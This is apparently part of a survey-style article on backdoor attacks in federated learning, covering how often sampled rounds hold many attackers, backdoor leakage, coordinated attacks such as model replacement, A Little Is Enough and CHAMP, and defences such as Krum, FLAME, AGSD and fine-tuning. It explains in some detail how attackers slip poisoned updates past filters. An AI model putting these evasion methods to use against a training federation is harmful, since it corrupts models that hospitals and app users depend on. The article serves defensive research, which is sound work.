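When a server samples only a few clients per round, the share of malicious clients can be well below a defence's limit overall and still exceed it in some rounds. Even if such rounds are unlikely, they eventually occur over a long training run. Repeated rounds also let attackers strengthen a backdoor gradually. They can still do this in a group of ten hospitals that all join every round, although the sampling problem doesn't arise there.

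### How often attackers fill half the places

Suppose the server picks $k$ clients from a large population in which a share $s$ is malicious. The number of attackers in the round then follows the binomial distribution, and the chance of drawing exactly $i$ of them is

$$P(i) = \binom{k}{i}\, s^i\,(1-s)^{k-i}$$

If each round selects ten clients at random and 10 percent of all clients are malicious, the chance that attackers fill at least half the places in a round is 0.16 percent. This rises to 3.3 percent when 20 percent of clients are malicious and to 15 percent when 30 percent are.

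If an event has probability $P$ in each round and the rounds are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in $T$ rounds is $1-(1-P)^T$. If 10 percent of clients are malicious, there is an 80 percent chance that attackers fill at least half the places in at least one of 1,000 rounds. Krum's guarantee fails sooner because it allows at most three attackers among ten clients, and about 1.3 percent of rounds, or roughly 13 in every 1,000, have four or more.

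In *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, Maric and Abbas (2026) give these formulas and stress that a round can break a rule's condition without ruining the model.

The binomial distribution overstates the risk in small federations. With exactly ten attackers among 100 clients, the hypergeometric distribution puts the share of such rounds at 0.07 percent instead of 0.16 percent, and the chance of at least one such round in 1,000 is 49 percent.

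Both calculations assume that attackers are available as often as honest clients. A malicious device can stay online all day, while many honest phones are switched off or out of range. If attackers are $a$ times as likely to take part, their expected share among the participants is, by Maric and Abbas's formula,

$$s' = \frac{a\,s}{a\,s + 1 - s}$$

If attackers make up 10 percent of all clients but are available twice as often as honest clients, they make up about 18 percent of participants. With ten clients per round, they then fill at least half the places in about 2.2 percent of rounds, nearly 14 times as often as if all clients were equally available.

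### What larger samples achieve and cost

The next table gives the binomial chance that attackers fill at least half the places in a round, followed by the chance that this happens at least once in 1,000 rounds.

| Clients per round | 10% malicious | 20% malicious | 30% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16%; 80% | 3.3%; almost 100% | 15%; almost 100% |
| 20 | 0.0007%; 0.7% | 0.26%; 93% | 4.8%; almost 100% |
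| 50 | almost 0; almost 0 | 0.0002%; 0.2% | 0.24%; 91% |
| 100 | almost 0; almost 0 | almost 0; almost 0 | 0.002%; 2% |

When 10 percent of clients are malicious, sampling 20 clients per round instead of 10 nearly eliminates the risk, but when 30 percent are malicious, even 50 per round are too few for a long training run.

Larger samples of clients require more communication and computation. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) reports that training with larger samples often reaches a given accuracy in fewer rounds but needs significantly more training examples. Larger samples are also more likely to include very slow clients, and training can take longer overall if the server waits for them.

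*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) calculates how many clients a server needs to sample. In its analysis, the server applies a robust rule that tolerates a set number of attackers per round, and the guarantee is lost if any round's sample contains more. If the server samples one client per round, for example, training is safe only if it never picks an attacker.

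For a malicious share $s$ below one half, $T$ rounds and an acceptable failure probability δ, their formula for a sufficient sample size is equivalent to

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{2\ln(4T/\delta)}{\ln\frac{1}{4s(1-s)}} \right\rceil + 2$$

For 500 rounds and a 1 percent chance of failure, this gives 26 clients at a malicious share of 10 percent, 57 at 20 percent, 143 at 30 percent and about 600 at 40 percent. The number of rounds matters much less than the malicious share because it appears only inside a logarithm. Tripling the rounds to 1,500 raises the requirement at a 10 percent share from 26 clients to 29.

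The server must also prepare for far more attackers than the overall share suggests. When 15 of 150 clients were malicious and the server sampled 26, Allouah and colleagues set the rule to tolerate 11 attackers, or 42 percent of the sample. The error that attackers can cause grows with the share the rule has to tolerate. Sampling more clients lowers that share, but only up to a point. At a malicious share of 20 percent, by their formula, the benefit levels off at about 186 sampled clients, however large the federation is.

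One experiment used 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, to train a model on handwritten characters for 500 rounds. The server used nearest-neighbour mixing followed by a trimmed mean. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients per round. The formula requires 57, which is sufficient but cautious. An exact calculation helps to explain the gap. The chance that attackers fill half the places at least once in 500 rounds is about 43 percent with 20 clients per round, but only about 1 percent with 30.

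Allouah and colleagues tested attacks on overall accuracy, not backdoors, which a minority can plant even when the sample is large enough.

### Backdoor leakage

Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) showed in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* that a small minority of malicious clients can succeed if training continues long enough. Operators often keep training a model because the data changes over time. A defence may block most of the malicious updates in each round, but the effects of those that get through can accumulate. Wang and colleagues call this backdoor leakage.

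In one experiment, a classifier of handwritten digits trained for 12,000 rounds, with attackers making up 3 percent of the participants. The attackers poisoned their data but otherwise followed the protocol. The defences included Multi-Krum, FLAME, FoolsGold, the geometric median and norm clipping. Attack success eventually approached 100 percent under all of them. Rounds that happened to select an unusually large share of attackers can't explain this, because attackers never exceeded 3 percent of a round.

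A filter that removes 95 percent of the poison still lets through as much over 12,000 rounds as would get through in 600 rounds with no filter.

Honest training works against this accumulation, because when malicious clients are absent, honest updates gradually overwrite the weights the backdoor relies on. Suppose a backdoor works fully at a strength of 100, and each round adds 0.1 while honest training removes 0.5 percent of the current strength. The strength then levels off at 20, where the two effects balance. If honest training removes only 0.05 percent, the balance point is 200, and the backdoor reaches full strength after about 1,400 rounds. These invented numbers show why a defence can look safe in a short test and fail later.

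Random selection can also hurt an attacker with very few clients. If the server picks one of them only once in 200 rounds, as in Shejwalkar and colleagues' example, honest training can weaken the backdoor for many rounds between attacks.

In the digit experiment, stopping training early worked against leakage when 3 percent of clients were malicious, because the model reached 99 percent accuracy on clean images while attack success was still no more than 1 percent. When 25 percent were malicious, the model learned the backdoor before its main task, so stopping early could not help.

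Wang and colleagues therefore proposed shadow learning, in which the server trains two models. The first learns from all clients, including the attackers, and keeps up with changing data. The second, called the shadow model, learns only from clients that pass a filter and stops training early. When the first model predicts the suspected target label, the shadow model's prediction replaces it. If the data for that label changes, the server trains a new shadow model from scratch.

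Wang and colleagues report that, on digit data distributed similarly across clients, attacks against shadow learning succeeded 0.7 percent of the time when 15 percent of clients were malicious and 5 percent of the time when 45 percent were. Attacks succeeded at least 98 percent of the time against every other defence in that comparison. When the data differed across clients, the success rates against shadow learning rose to 3 and 11 percent.

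This protection requires each client to send the server a summary of how the model represents the client's examples of the suspected label. In a less revealing version, clients summarise all their data together. This still worked when clients had similar data, but when their data differed, the backdoor succeeded 57 to 74 percent of the time.

### Remembering earlier updates

Most rules use only the current round's contributions, so a server that also uses earlier rounds has more information. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) proposed DeMoA, in which the server stores the latest contribution from every client. In each round, the server applies a robust rule to the new contributions together with the stored ones from clients it did not select. If 20 percent of all clients are malicious, 20 percent of the contributions in every round come from attackers, even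 when most of the clients selected for that round are malicious.

Each client contributes its momentum, which varies less at random than a single gradient, so it is harder for attackers to hide a small push in the same direction every round. The server also gradually shrinks stored contributions, so old ones count for less.

Otsuka and colleagues tested DeMoA with 25 clients, five of them malicious. Each client had a 10 percent chance of joining a round, so 2.5 took part on average. With so few taking part, attackers outnumber honest clients in about 7 percent of rounds. On CIFAR-10, two standard training methods collapsed during the first pass over the data, even with robust aggregation. DeMoA trained stably and had the best accuracy in most settings, though it did poorly with some aggregation rules.

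The mathematical guarantee covers a much smaller share of malicious clients than the experiment tested. In Otsuka and colleagues' simplified case, the guarantee requires a malicious share below $1/(600(1-p))$, where $p$ is the chance that a client joins a round. At $p = 0.1$, that is about 0.2 percent, compared with 20 percent in the experiment. The attacks in the experiment again aimed to reduce accuracy, not to plant backdoors.

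Memory use also limits the method. For a network with 1.7 million weights, stored at four bytes each, the server needs about 7 megabytes per client, or 7 terabytes for a million clients.

### Keeping a record of trust

In *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning*, Ali, Nepal and colleagues (2024) repeated the usual backdoor tests on defences that trust the larger group of updates, but chose clients at random. Attack success rose gradually overall and jumped in rounds where attackers outnumbered honest clients.

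Their own defence, AGSD, doesn't assume that the larger group is honest. It works in four steps:

1. The server scales all updates to the same length and averages them into a provisional model, which may contain the backdoor.
2. It sorts the updates into two groups by direction.
3. It slightly alters a few images of its own so that the provisional model misclassifies them, then tests each client's model on them. Models with a backdoor tend to give the attacker's label to many of these images, and with unusual confidence. The server scores each client accordingly and chooses the group with the higher average score, whatever its size.
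4. It uses updates from the chosen group only if the client's trust record is positive.

The server adds $\gamma_i/\gamma_{\max}$ points to the record of each client in the chosen group and subtracts $1-\gamma_i/\gamma_{\max}$ from the record of each client in the rejected group, where $\gamma_i$ is the client's score and $\gamma_{\max}$ is the highest score in the round. A rejected client that scored 90 percent of the maximum loses only 0.1 points, while one that scored 20 percent loses 0.8. In a round without attackers, the server still rejects one of the two groups, but the scores are close together, so the rejected honest clients lose little.

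In the main tests, 45 of the 100 clients were malicious, and the server chose ten of the 100 each round. The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Defence | Visible trigger | Invisible trigger | Neurotoxin | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 97 | 100 | 73 | 73 |
| Multi-Krum | 29 | 3 | 97 | 6 |
| FLAME | 89 | 50 | 90 | 42 |
| AGSD | 6 | 2 | 5 | 9 |

AGSD's accuracy on clean images was 72 percent without an attack and 70 or 71 percent under attack. On German traffic signs, it kept the success rate of all four attacks at or below 8 percent.

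These tests provide little evidence about how older defences perform when 10 percent of clients are malicious. When 45 of 100 clients are malicious, attackers outnumber honest clients among those selected in about a quarter of rounds, but at 10 percent they almost never do.

Ali and colleagues also raised the malicious share to 85 percent. At that level, about 18 percent of rounds contain only attackers, so the server has no honest group to choose. The visible-trigger attack still succeeded less than 15 percent of the time, because most attackers had a negative trust record. Accuracy on clean images fell as the malicious share rose, since the server had fewer honest clients to learn from.

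A patient attacker could try to earn trust first. AGSD accepted updates from malicious clients while they behaved honestly for 30 rounds, then detected the change and lowered their records once they attacked. But the server chose only ten of 100 clients per round, so each had taken part only about three times before the attack and could have gained at most about three points. The published formula sets no upper limit on a record, so a client that behaves well for 1,000 rounds could build up a much higher one. The record would then offer little protection if the server put that client in the wrong group.

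The AGSD defence typically needs the server to hold 50 images, though images from a different dataset also worked in most tests. On traffic signs, a round with AGSD took about five times as long as with other defences.

Heterogeneous data caused more serious problems. In one test, 70 percent of the images of each class went to a particular group of clients. AGSD's accuracy fell to 9 percent when the server held traffic-sign images. When the server held images from another dataset, accuracy was 54 percent and the backdoor worked 45 percent of the time. FLAME kept 92 percent accuracy in the same test, but the backdoor worked 96 percent of the time.

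AGSD and DeMoA need access to individual clients' updates, which rules out secure aggregation. They also need to identify returning clients, so an attacker who can easily register new accounts can abandon those with bad records. Both methods depend on clients returning often. With 100 clients and ten per round, each takes part about once in ten rounds. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' simulation, with 34,000 clients and 50 per round, each would take part about once in 680 rounds.

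## Why are many coordinated attackers harder to stop than one?

A lone attacker has to send an update that stands out, while a group can get the same result with updates that look ordinary. Suppose 100 clients take part in a round and the server weights them equally. In the model-replacement attack described earlier, a lone attacker has to multiply its update by 100. Twenty attackers who work together need a factor of only 5 each. With $m$ attackers among $n$ clients, the factor is

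$$\frac{n}{m}$$

or one divided by the malicious share. It is 10 when attackers make up 10 percent of the round and 2.5 when they make up 40 percent.

When the server caps the length of updates, more attackers can plant a backdoor in fewer rounds. If the cap equals the length of the attacker's original update, a lone attacker moves the model one hundredth of the way to the backdoored version in each round and needs 100 rounds, while twenty attackers need five. Honest training has much less time to counteract the backdoor in five rounds than in 100.

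### What attackers can divide among themselves

Bagdasaryan and colleagues multiplied the malicious update by 100 in both main experiments. When the server picked several malicious clients in the same round, those clients split the enlarged update so that the parts added up to one backdoored model. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who used this method with 1 percent of the clients did as well as one who controlled 20 percent and only poisoned data.

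Attackers can also divide the trigger among malicious clients, as in the DBA attack, which Xie, Huang and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each client trains the model on only part of the trigger, but the complete trigger activates the backdoor in the finished model. The malicious updates also resemble one another less, which makes them harder for FoolsGold to detect.

How much this helps in practice is unclear. Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, found that DBA got past three defences on CIFAR-10 but was weaker on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photos. Fenaux and colleagues could not get it to work on CIFAR-10 even against plain averaging, where it succeeded less than 2 percent of the time, and they report that other groups had the same trouble. One possible reason is that the original tests guaranteed a certain number of malicious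 clients in each round, a setup Fang and Chen consider unrealistic.

In *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), the attackers all send the same update instead of dividing the attack among themselves. They use their own clients' data to estimate how much honest updates vary, then choose a value for each weight that is slightly to one side of the honest average and well within the normal spread. They don't need to see any honest client's update.

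More attackers can pull the median further because they need fewer honest clients to complete a majority. To move the median of 100 clients to a chosen value, attackers need about 51 clients at or beyond that value. Ten attackers need 41 honest clients there, so they have to choose a value close to the honest average. Forty attackers need only 11, so they can choose a value much further away. They can also estimate the spread of honest values using data from four times as many clients.

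### The same defence against two, four, six and eight attackers

Fang and Chen kept the defence, Bulyan, fixed and increased the number of attackers. Bulyan first selects updates with a rule such as Krum and then trims extreme values for each weight. It requires $n \ge 4f + 3$, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ is the number of attackers the server prepares for, so a server with 20 clients can prepare for at most four.

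The attack changes only the roughly 1 percent of the model's weights that matter least to its ordinary task, and it adapts the trigger to the model. Against Bulyan, the attack put more emphasis on keeping the malicious updates close to the global model. The table gives results after 100 rounds, in percent.

| Malicious clients out of 20 | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet: attack success | Tiny-ImageNet: accuracy |
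|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 66 | 10 | 26 |
| 4 | 61 | 63 | 93 | 26 |
| 6 | 81 | 61 | 100 | 23 |
| 8 | 89 | 57 | 100 | 19 |

On CIFAR-10, two attackers had a success rate of about 10 percent, the same as would be expected from a model without a backdoor. Four attackers succeeded most of the time, even though the server was set up to handle exactly four.

Halfway through training, the success rate rose less regularly with the number of attackers. The general trend is clear, but individual figures are noisy: after 50 rounds on CIFAR-10, six attackers had a success rate of 17 percent, while four had 37 percent.

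### Large deviations and small ones

*Hammer and Anvil* (2025, since revised), by Fenaux and colleagues, explains why attackers can often get past defences. It sorts attacks by how far the malicious updates deviate from the mean of all updates, and defences by the size of deviation they can handle.

Robust aggregation and outlier detection stop large deviations but have to let small ones through, because honest updates also differ from the mean. According to Fenaux and colleagues, removal methods such as further training on trusted data erase backdoors that came from small deviations but not large ones.

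An attacker can get past a filter by sending updates small enough to pass, or past a removal step by sending updates too large for it to remove. Combining the two is safe only if the removal step can deal with everything the filter lets through. Suppose a filter blocks every update more than 10 units from the mean, and the removal step erases any backdoor built from deviations of up to 6 units. An attacker whose updates deviate by between 6 and 10 units gets past both. Stacking several filters doesn't help with this, because they all let small deviations pass.

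By sending identical updates, coordinated attackers can get past some filters at a greater distance from the mean than a lone attacker could. The effects of their updates also combine, so a deviation that would be harmless from one client may leave a lasting backdoor when eight clients send it.

### How the single defences broke

Fenaux and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, giving an almost all-knowing attacker control of one, two, four or eight of them. They counted an attack as successful if the backdoor worked at least half the time.

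One attacker was enough to break Krum. It mixed its malicious update with the average of the honest ones until the result was close enough to them for Krum to select. The mixture remained between 40 and 60 percent malicious throughout training, and Krum selected it in every round. Averaged over three runs, the backdoor worked 97 percent of the time and accuracy was 80 percent. In the run described in detail, the attack also made the model more accurate and its training more stable. Krum normally applies one client's update and discards the rest, but the attacker's update included the average of all the honest ones.

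One attacker also got past norm clipping by scaling its update to exactly the permitted length. The backdoor worked 90 percent of the time, and accuracy was 88 percent. With eight attackers, the backdoor succeeded at every limit Fenaux and colleagues tried. The strictest limits delayed it but reduced accuracy by up to 20 percent.

A second attacker was enough to defeat median-of-means, in which the server divides clients into random groups, averages each group, and takes the median of the averages. One attacker reached only 6 percent backdoor success, while two reached almost 100 percent, with accuracy at 83 percent. The two attackers sent enlarged updates that distorted their own groups' averages, which shifted the median for every weight slightly in the backdoor's favour. Repeating the grouping ten times and averaging the results did not help.

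In the revised version of the paper, FLAME also failed with two attackers. Multi-Metrics, a filter that compares updates using several distance measures at once, failed with four.

For Krum and norm clipping, the number of attackers hardly mattered at this stage, because one well-informed attacker was enough. It mattered more when the server later tried to remove the backdoor.

### Adding fine-tuning on trusted data

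The paper proposes using a filter during training and then fine-tuning the finished model on trusted data. The fine-tuning step adapts an existing method called super-fine-tuning, which repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. The high rates are meant to remove the backdoor and the low ones to restore accuracy. On federated models, the original method destroyed accuracy without removing the backdoor. Fenaux and colleagues fixed this by capping the size of the gradient in each step.

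The server had 2,000 trusted images, which was 4 percent of the training set and nearly as many as the 2,400 that each client held. The next table shows the attack success rate, in percent, before and after fine-tuning for a BadNets-style trigger, averaged over three runs.

| Defence during training | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 4 attackers | 8 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 100 → 87 | 100 → 94 | 100 → 92 | 100 → 99 |
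| Norm clipping | 90 → 17 | 100 → 40 | 100 → 68 | 100 → 84 |
| Median-of-means | 6 → 5 | 100 → 85 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 91 |
| Krum | 97 → 12 | 99 → 11 | 100 → 19 | 100 → 36 |

The row for norm clipping shows the effect of the number of attackers most clearly. Before fine-tuning, the attack success rate was close to 100 percent with two, four or eight attackers, but fine-tuning removed much less of the backdoor as the number of attackers grew. Each attacker's update had the same length limit, so eight attackers together could push the model eight times as far as one.

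Krum limits this effect because it applies only one update per round, however many attackers there are. With Krum, the success rate after fine-tuning stayed below 50 percent in all eight combinations of attacker count and trigger. It never exceeded 10 percent for the second trigger, a pattern blended into the whole image.

The same held when clients had heterogeneous data (a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.5) and on handwritten digits, where the backdoor worked 24 percent of the time with eight attackers. In the revised version, Fenaux and colleagues report that no attack defeated fine-tuning combined with Krum, FLAME or Multi-Metrics.

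### How far to trust the combined defence

Whether the defence was "never defeated" depends on the attack success rate that counts as defeat. With eight attackers, a BadNets backdoor still worked 36 percent of the time after Krum and fine-tuning, compared with about 3 percent when an ordinary BadNets attack failed to get past Krum. Ye and colleagues, in their tests on heterogeneous data, required an attack success rate below 20 percent. By that standard, Krum with fine-tuning would pass with four attackers, at 19 percent, and fail with eight.

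Combining Krum with fine-tuning would also fail the requirement that accuracy fall by no more than 3 percent. With the BadNets trigger, accuracy was 75 or 76 percent after Krum and fine-tuning, compared with 83 to 85 percent for models trained with plain averaging under the same attack. Most of this loss came from Krum. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy by between 1 and 4 points for this trigger.

With 500 trusted images instead of 2,000, accuracy fell much further, to between 57 and 64 percent across both triggers, although the attack success rate stayed below 27 percent. For most of the other filters, the smaller set removed more backdoors. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to the few images and forgets much of what it learned before, including the backdoor.

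The trusted images also came from the same dataset as the clients' images, which makes fine-tuning easier than it would be for a server that had to collect its own. On handwritten digits, a model trained from scratch on 2,400 trusted images reached 94.7 percent accuracy. The federated model reached at least 97.4 percent after fine-tuning, about 3 points more than the server could have achieved alone.

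The attacks may not have been the strongest possible against the combination of filtering and fine-tuning. Fenaux and colleagues argue that the attacks were suitably adapted because each attacker sent the largest deviation that would pass the filter, and this should be the hardest to remove afterwards. Their argument assumes that the size of a deviation determines whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning.

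Some of their own results are the opposite of what that assumption predicts. They also tested several older attacks against fine-tuning with no filter. Model replacement, which they classify as a large deviation, fell from almost 100 percent success to 6 percent. Neurotoxin, which they classify as a small one, stayed at 99 percent. This may be because small updates sent over many rounds can add up. If so, the size of a single update is a poor guide to what fine-tuning can remove. An attacker who chose both the size and direction of its updates to survive fine-tuning might do better than those in the experiment.

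One tested attack, Forget-Me-Not, was designed to survive super-fine-tuning. With eight attackers and no filter, fine-tuning reduced its success rate from 96 to 36 percent, but an ordinary BadNets attack in the same setting still had a rate of 99 percent. An attack built to resist fine-tuning should not do worse than one that was not, so this version of Forget-Me-Not was probably weak, and its failure is little evidence of how well the defence works.

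Fenaux and colleagues also never ran six of the 13 attacks they designed. For these six, they argue that a defence can be broken but give no measured success rate.

Fang and Chen's earlier experiments offer some independent support for half of the theory, the claim that removal alone isn't enough. With four malicious clients out of 20, their attack survived three defences that refine the model, on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Two of these defences train the new global model to imitate the combined predictions of the clients' models, and the third prunes parts of the network that clients rank as least active. However, none of the three fine-tunes the model on trusted data, and Fang and Chen did not combine them with a filter, so the evidence for the combination comes from Fenaux and colleagues' own tests.

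### An attacker who sees only the global model

A real attacker normally sees only its own clients and the global model that the server sends out. A defence that fails against an attacker who can read every honest update may therefore still be safe in practice.

*Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) describes an attacker that controlled one of ten clients, had no accomplices, and did not know the server's rule. In each round of the attack, called CHAMP, the attacker uses the global model to estimate whether its last update was accepted. If the update seems to have been rejected, the attacker makes the next one more like an ordinary update, and if it seems to have been accepted, the attacker puts more weight on the backdoor.

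To make this estimate, the attacker trains six small models on its own data, three with the backdoor and three without. It then trains a classifier to recognize from a model's outputs whether it has the backdoor, and applies it to the new global model. The researchers found that the classifier detected traces of a backdoor before the trigger began to work, so the attacker could adjust sooner than if it had only tested the trigger.

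They compared CHAMP with ordinary data poisoning against nine robust rules. The next table gives the percentage attack success rate against eight of them. DAI compares the directions of the updates, and RLR, described earlier, checks how far clients agree on the sign of each change.

| Rule | Fashion-MNIST: ordinary poisoning | Fashion-MNIST: CHAMP | CIFAR-10: ordinary poisoning | CIFAR-10: CHAMP |
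|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0 | 100 | 3 | 100 |
| Multi-Krum | 0 | 99 | 1 | 83 |
| Bulyan | 0 | 96 | 1 | 82 |
| DAI | 0 | 98 | 2 | 34 |
| RLR | 30 | 100 | 26 | 97 |
| Median | 24 | 20 | 18 | 29 |
| Geometric median | 100 | 98 | 43 | 46 |
| FoolsGold | 99 | 99 | 47 | 48 |

Attack success rose most against the four rules that had almost completely stopped ordinary poisoning. All four select which updates to accept, so an attacker who learns to get accepted gains a great deal. On CIFAR-10, CHAMP succeeded more often against Krum, Multi-Krum or Bulyan than ordinary poisoning did against plain averaging, where it succeeded 51 percent of the time. Selection gives an accepted attacker more influence. One client in ten has 10 percent of the weight in a plain average. In this experiment Multi-Krum averaged only three updates, so an attacker among them had a third of the weight. Krum keeps only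 one update, so an attacker it selected had all the weight.

CHAMP got much less feedback from the median, which never accepts or rejects a whole update and so gives the attacker no clear signal about whether its last one got through. But the median was already weaker against ordinary poisoning.

These results somewhat overstate how well the attack would work for an attacker who doesn't know which rule is in use. CHAMP needs a way to measure how far its update is from an ordinary one, and McGaughey and colleagues tried three and reported the best for each rule. Against Krum, one measure gave 100 percent success and another gave 2 percent. For an attacker who can't choose by rule, they recommend Huber loss, which gives less weight to extreme differences. With this measure alone, the attack still reached 100 percent against Krum, 83 percent against Multi-Krum and 82 percent against Bulyan on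 CIFAR-10. It was less reliable elsewhere. Against RLR, it succeeded 75 percent of the time with a trigger of 3 by 3 pixels but only 3 percent of the time with a larger one, although larger triggers are usually easier to learn.

The set-up also helped the attacker. All ten clients had similar data and took part in every round, so the attacker could see the effect of each update straight away. An attacker using a phone that the server picks once in several hundred rounds would get almost no such feedback. The result therefore applies more to a small group of hospitals than to an app with millions of users.

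CHAMP shows that a single attacker can hide among honest clients, at least from rules that select updates. That attacker did not face fine-tuning afterwards, however, and additional attackers made the most difference against fine-tuning in Fenaux and colleagues' experiments.

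## What does removing a backdoor cost in accuracy?

In published tests, defences that removed most of a backdoor have lowered main-task accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 50 percentage points. The loss grows with the share of malicious clients the server prepares for, whether or not anyone attacks. Much of the loss falls on clients with unusual data, and an average over all clients can hide it.

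### Four ways to lose accuracy

When a filter rejects honest clients, the model loses what it could have learned from their data. Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, measured how often this happens among 20 clients with heterogeneous data, four of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, FLAME caught almost every attacker but also rejected 32 percent of the honest clients, about five of 16. This is consistent with FLAME keeping the smallest majority it can, 11 of the 20 clients. Mean accuracy across three attacks was 83.3 percent with FLAME, compared with 90.1 percent with plain averaging. A cut-down version of another filter, Snowball, rejected 88 percent of the honest clients, and accuracy fell to 54.9 percent.

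Rejecting honest clients doesn't always reduce accuracy this much. In tests in *MARS* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2025), FLAME rejected 31 percent of honest clients under two attacks on CIFAR-10, yet the model's accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of its accuracy with a filter that rejected none. The server drew 20 of 100 clients each round and the clients' data differed less, so the model could probably learn the same things from other clients.

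Clipping lowers accuracy when the limit is so low that it shrinks honest updates. The server could take larger steps to compensate, but this would enlarge the attackers' contribution by the same factor. Noise can also lower accuracy because it randomly changes every weight, including those the main task depends on.

Removing a backdoor after training can overwrite useful weights. Fine-Pruning, for example, deletes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean data and then briefly retrains the model. In *SCRUB-FL*, Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) found that it reduced attack success on CIFAR-10 from 98 to 9 percent, while accuracy fell from 81.7 to 72.7 percent. On German traffic signs, attack success fell from 99 to 10 percent, but accuracy fell from 96.2 to 42.4 percent. They attribute the lost accuracy to neurons that respond to the trigger but also help to recognise ordinary images.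 Fine-tuning can do less damage. In the defence of Fenaux and colleagues, which combines it with Krum, most of the accuracy loss came from Krum.

### Preparing for more attackers

The model loses more accuracy when the defence must withstand a larger share of malicious clients. With a trimmed mean, for example, a server set to withstand 40 percent malicious clients drops the highest 40 percent and the lowest 40 percent of the values for each weight. With 100 clients, it averages only 20 values, even if all 100 clients are honest.

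The loss of precision is smaller than this suggests, because the discarded values still help determine which values are in the middle. If honest values follow a normal distribution, the average of those 20 is about as precise as a plain average of 72 clients. The loss can be much greater when a minority of honest clients sends values that differ from the rest. Suppose 15 of 100 honest clients hold photos of a rare animal and send +1 for some weight, while the other 85 send 0. The table shows the result at each setting with no attackers.

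| Trimmed from each end | Values averaged | Plain average of equal precision | Result in the rare-animal example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 clients | 0.15 |
| 10% | 80 | 94 clients | 0.06 |
| 20% | 60 | 87 clients | 0 |
| 30% | 40 | 80 clients | 0 |
| 40% | 20 | 72 clients | 0 |

A server that trims 20 percent or more from each end ignores the 15 clients completely, just as it would ignore 15 attackers who sent the same values.

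### Clipping and weak noise in 2019

Early results suggested that defenses could protect against backdoors with almost no loss of accuracy. Sun and colleagues trained a digit classifier on the handwriting of 3,383 people, with about 100 images per person. Each training round used 30 clients. The attacker wanted the model to classify 7s written by 30 particular people as 1s. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of those 7s.

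When one attacker took part in every round, making up 3.3 percent of participants, a clipping limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on accuracy. A limit of 5 did not stop it, but adding a little random noise helped, again with little loss of accuracy. Even without a defence, the attack weakened once fewer than 1 percent of clients were malicious.

Clipping reduced accuracy only slightly here because it rarely shortened honest clients' updates. In most rounds, 90 percent of those updates were shorter than 2, and the limit was 3. A larger malicious share would have required a lower limit. With equal weights, one attacker among 30 clients can move the average by at most 3/30 = 0.1 per round. To hold three attackers to the same total, the server would have to lower the limit to 1, which would halve an honest update of length 2. With 12 attackers, or 40 percent, the limit would be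 0.25, which would shrink that update to an eighth of its length. This calculation assumes that the attackers' combined effect on the average determines whether they succeed, which is only roughly true.

### How edge cases changed the picture

In the attack that Sun and colleagues tested, honest clients had correctly labeled examples of the targeted inputs, and training on those examples worked against the backdoor. The edge-case backdoors in *Attack of the Tails* largely avoid this problem because they target rare inputs.

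Wang and colleagues support this choice with a theorem about adversarial examples, which are inputs with a slight alteration that makes a model answer wrongly. If such alterations work on a set of rare inputs, an attacker can change the weights of one layer so that the model gives the same wrong answers without any alteration to the inputs. Its answers on ordinary inputs stay exactly the same. The required change is no larger than

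$$\lVert W - W' \rVert \le \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho}$$

Here $W$ and $W'$ are the layer's weights before and after the change, ε is the size of the alteration to the inputs, and $|D_{\text{edge}}|$ is the number of rare inputs. ρ, the smallest singular value of the layer's responses, is small when the layer responds to different inputs in nearly the same way. A companion bound shows that the required change grows as the rare inputs become more like ordinary ones, which makes truly unusual inputs the better choice.

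The theorem covers fully connected networks and requires the layer to have at least as many neurons as there are examples, counting both ordinary and rare ones. A layer with a few thousand neurons can't meet this condition for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so the theorem doesn't prove that such a backdoor exists in every practical model.

The experiments are more direct evidence. Across five tasks, malicious clients making up 0.5 to 1 percent of the total could plant edge-case backdoors. On CIFAR-10 and a sentiment-analysis task, attackers who kept the norm of their updates small got past clipping, weak noise, Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median.

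Wang, Koyejo and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks*, later tested weak noise against an edge-case attack. On CIFAR-10, with 20 percent malicious clients, accuracy fell from 67.9 percent under plain averaging to 45.4 percent with noise, while attack success rose from 72 to 83 percent. On Twitter posts, with 10 percent malicious clients, noise lowered attack success only from 44 to 37 percent and reduced accuracy by 5.5 points. The 2019 finding that noise could protect a model with little loss of accuracy therefore depended on a weaker attack and a small share of malicious clients.

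### Clients with rare data look like attackers

If a federation of ten hospitals includes one children's hospital, a filter may reject its updates because, like an attacker's, they differ from the rest. The finished model would then work worst for children, whose data is scarce at the other hospitals.

Wang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 200 clients. They divided photos of Southwest Airlines planes between an attacker, who labelled them "truck", and ten honest clients, who labelled them correctly. Krum never selected any of these 11 clients during training. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only when several of the honest clients with these rare photos took part in the same round.

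Noise had a similar effect. As the researchers increased it, accuracy on Southwest planes fell further than accuracy on ordinary images.

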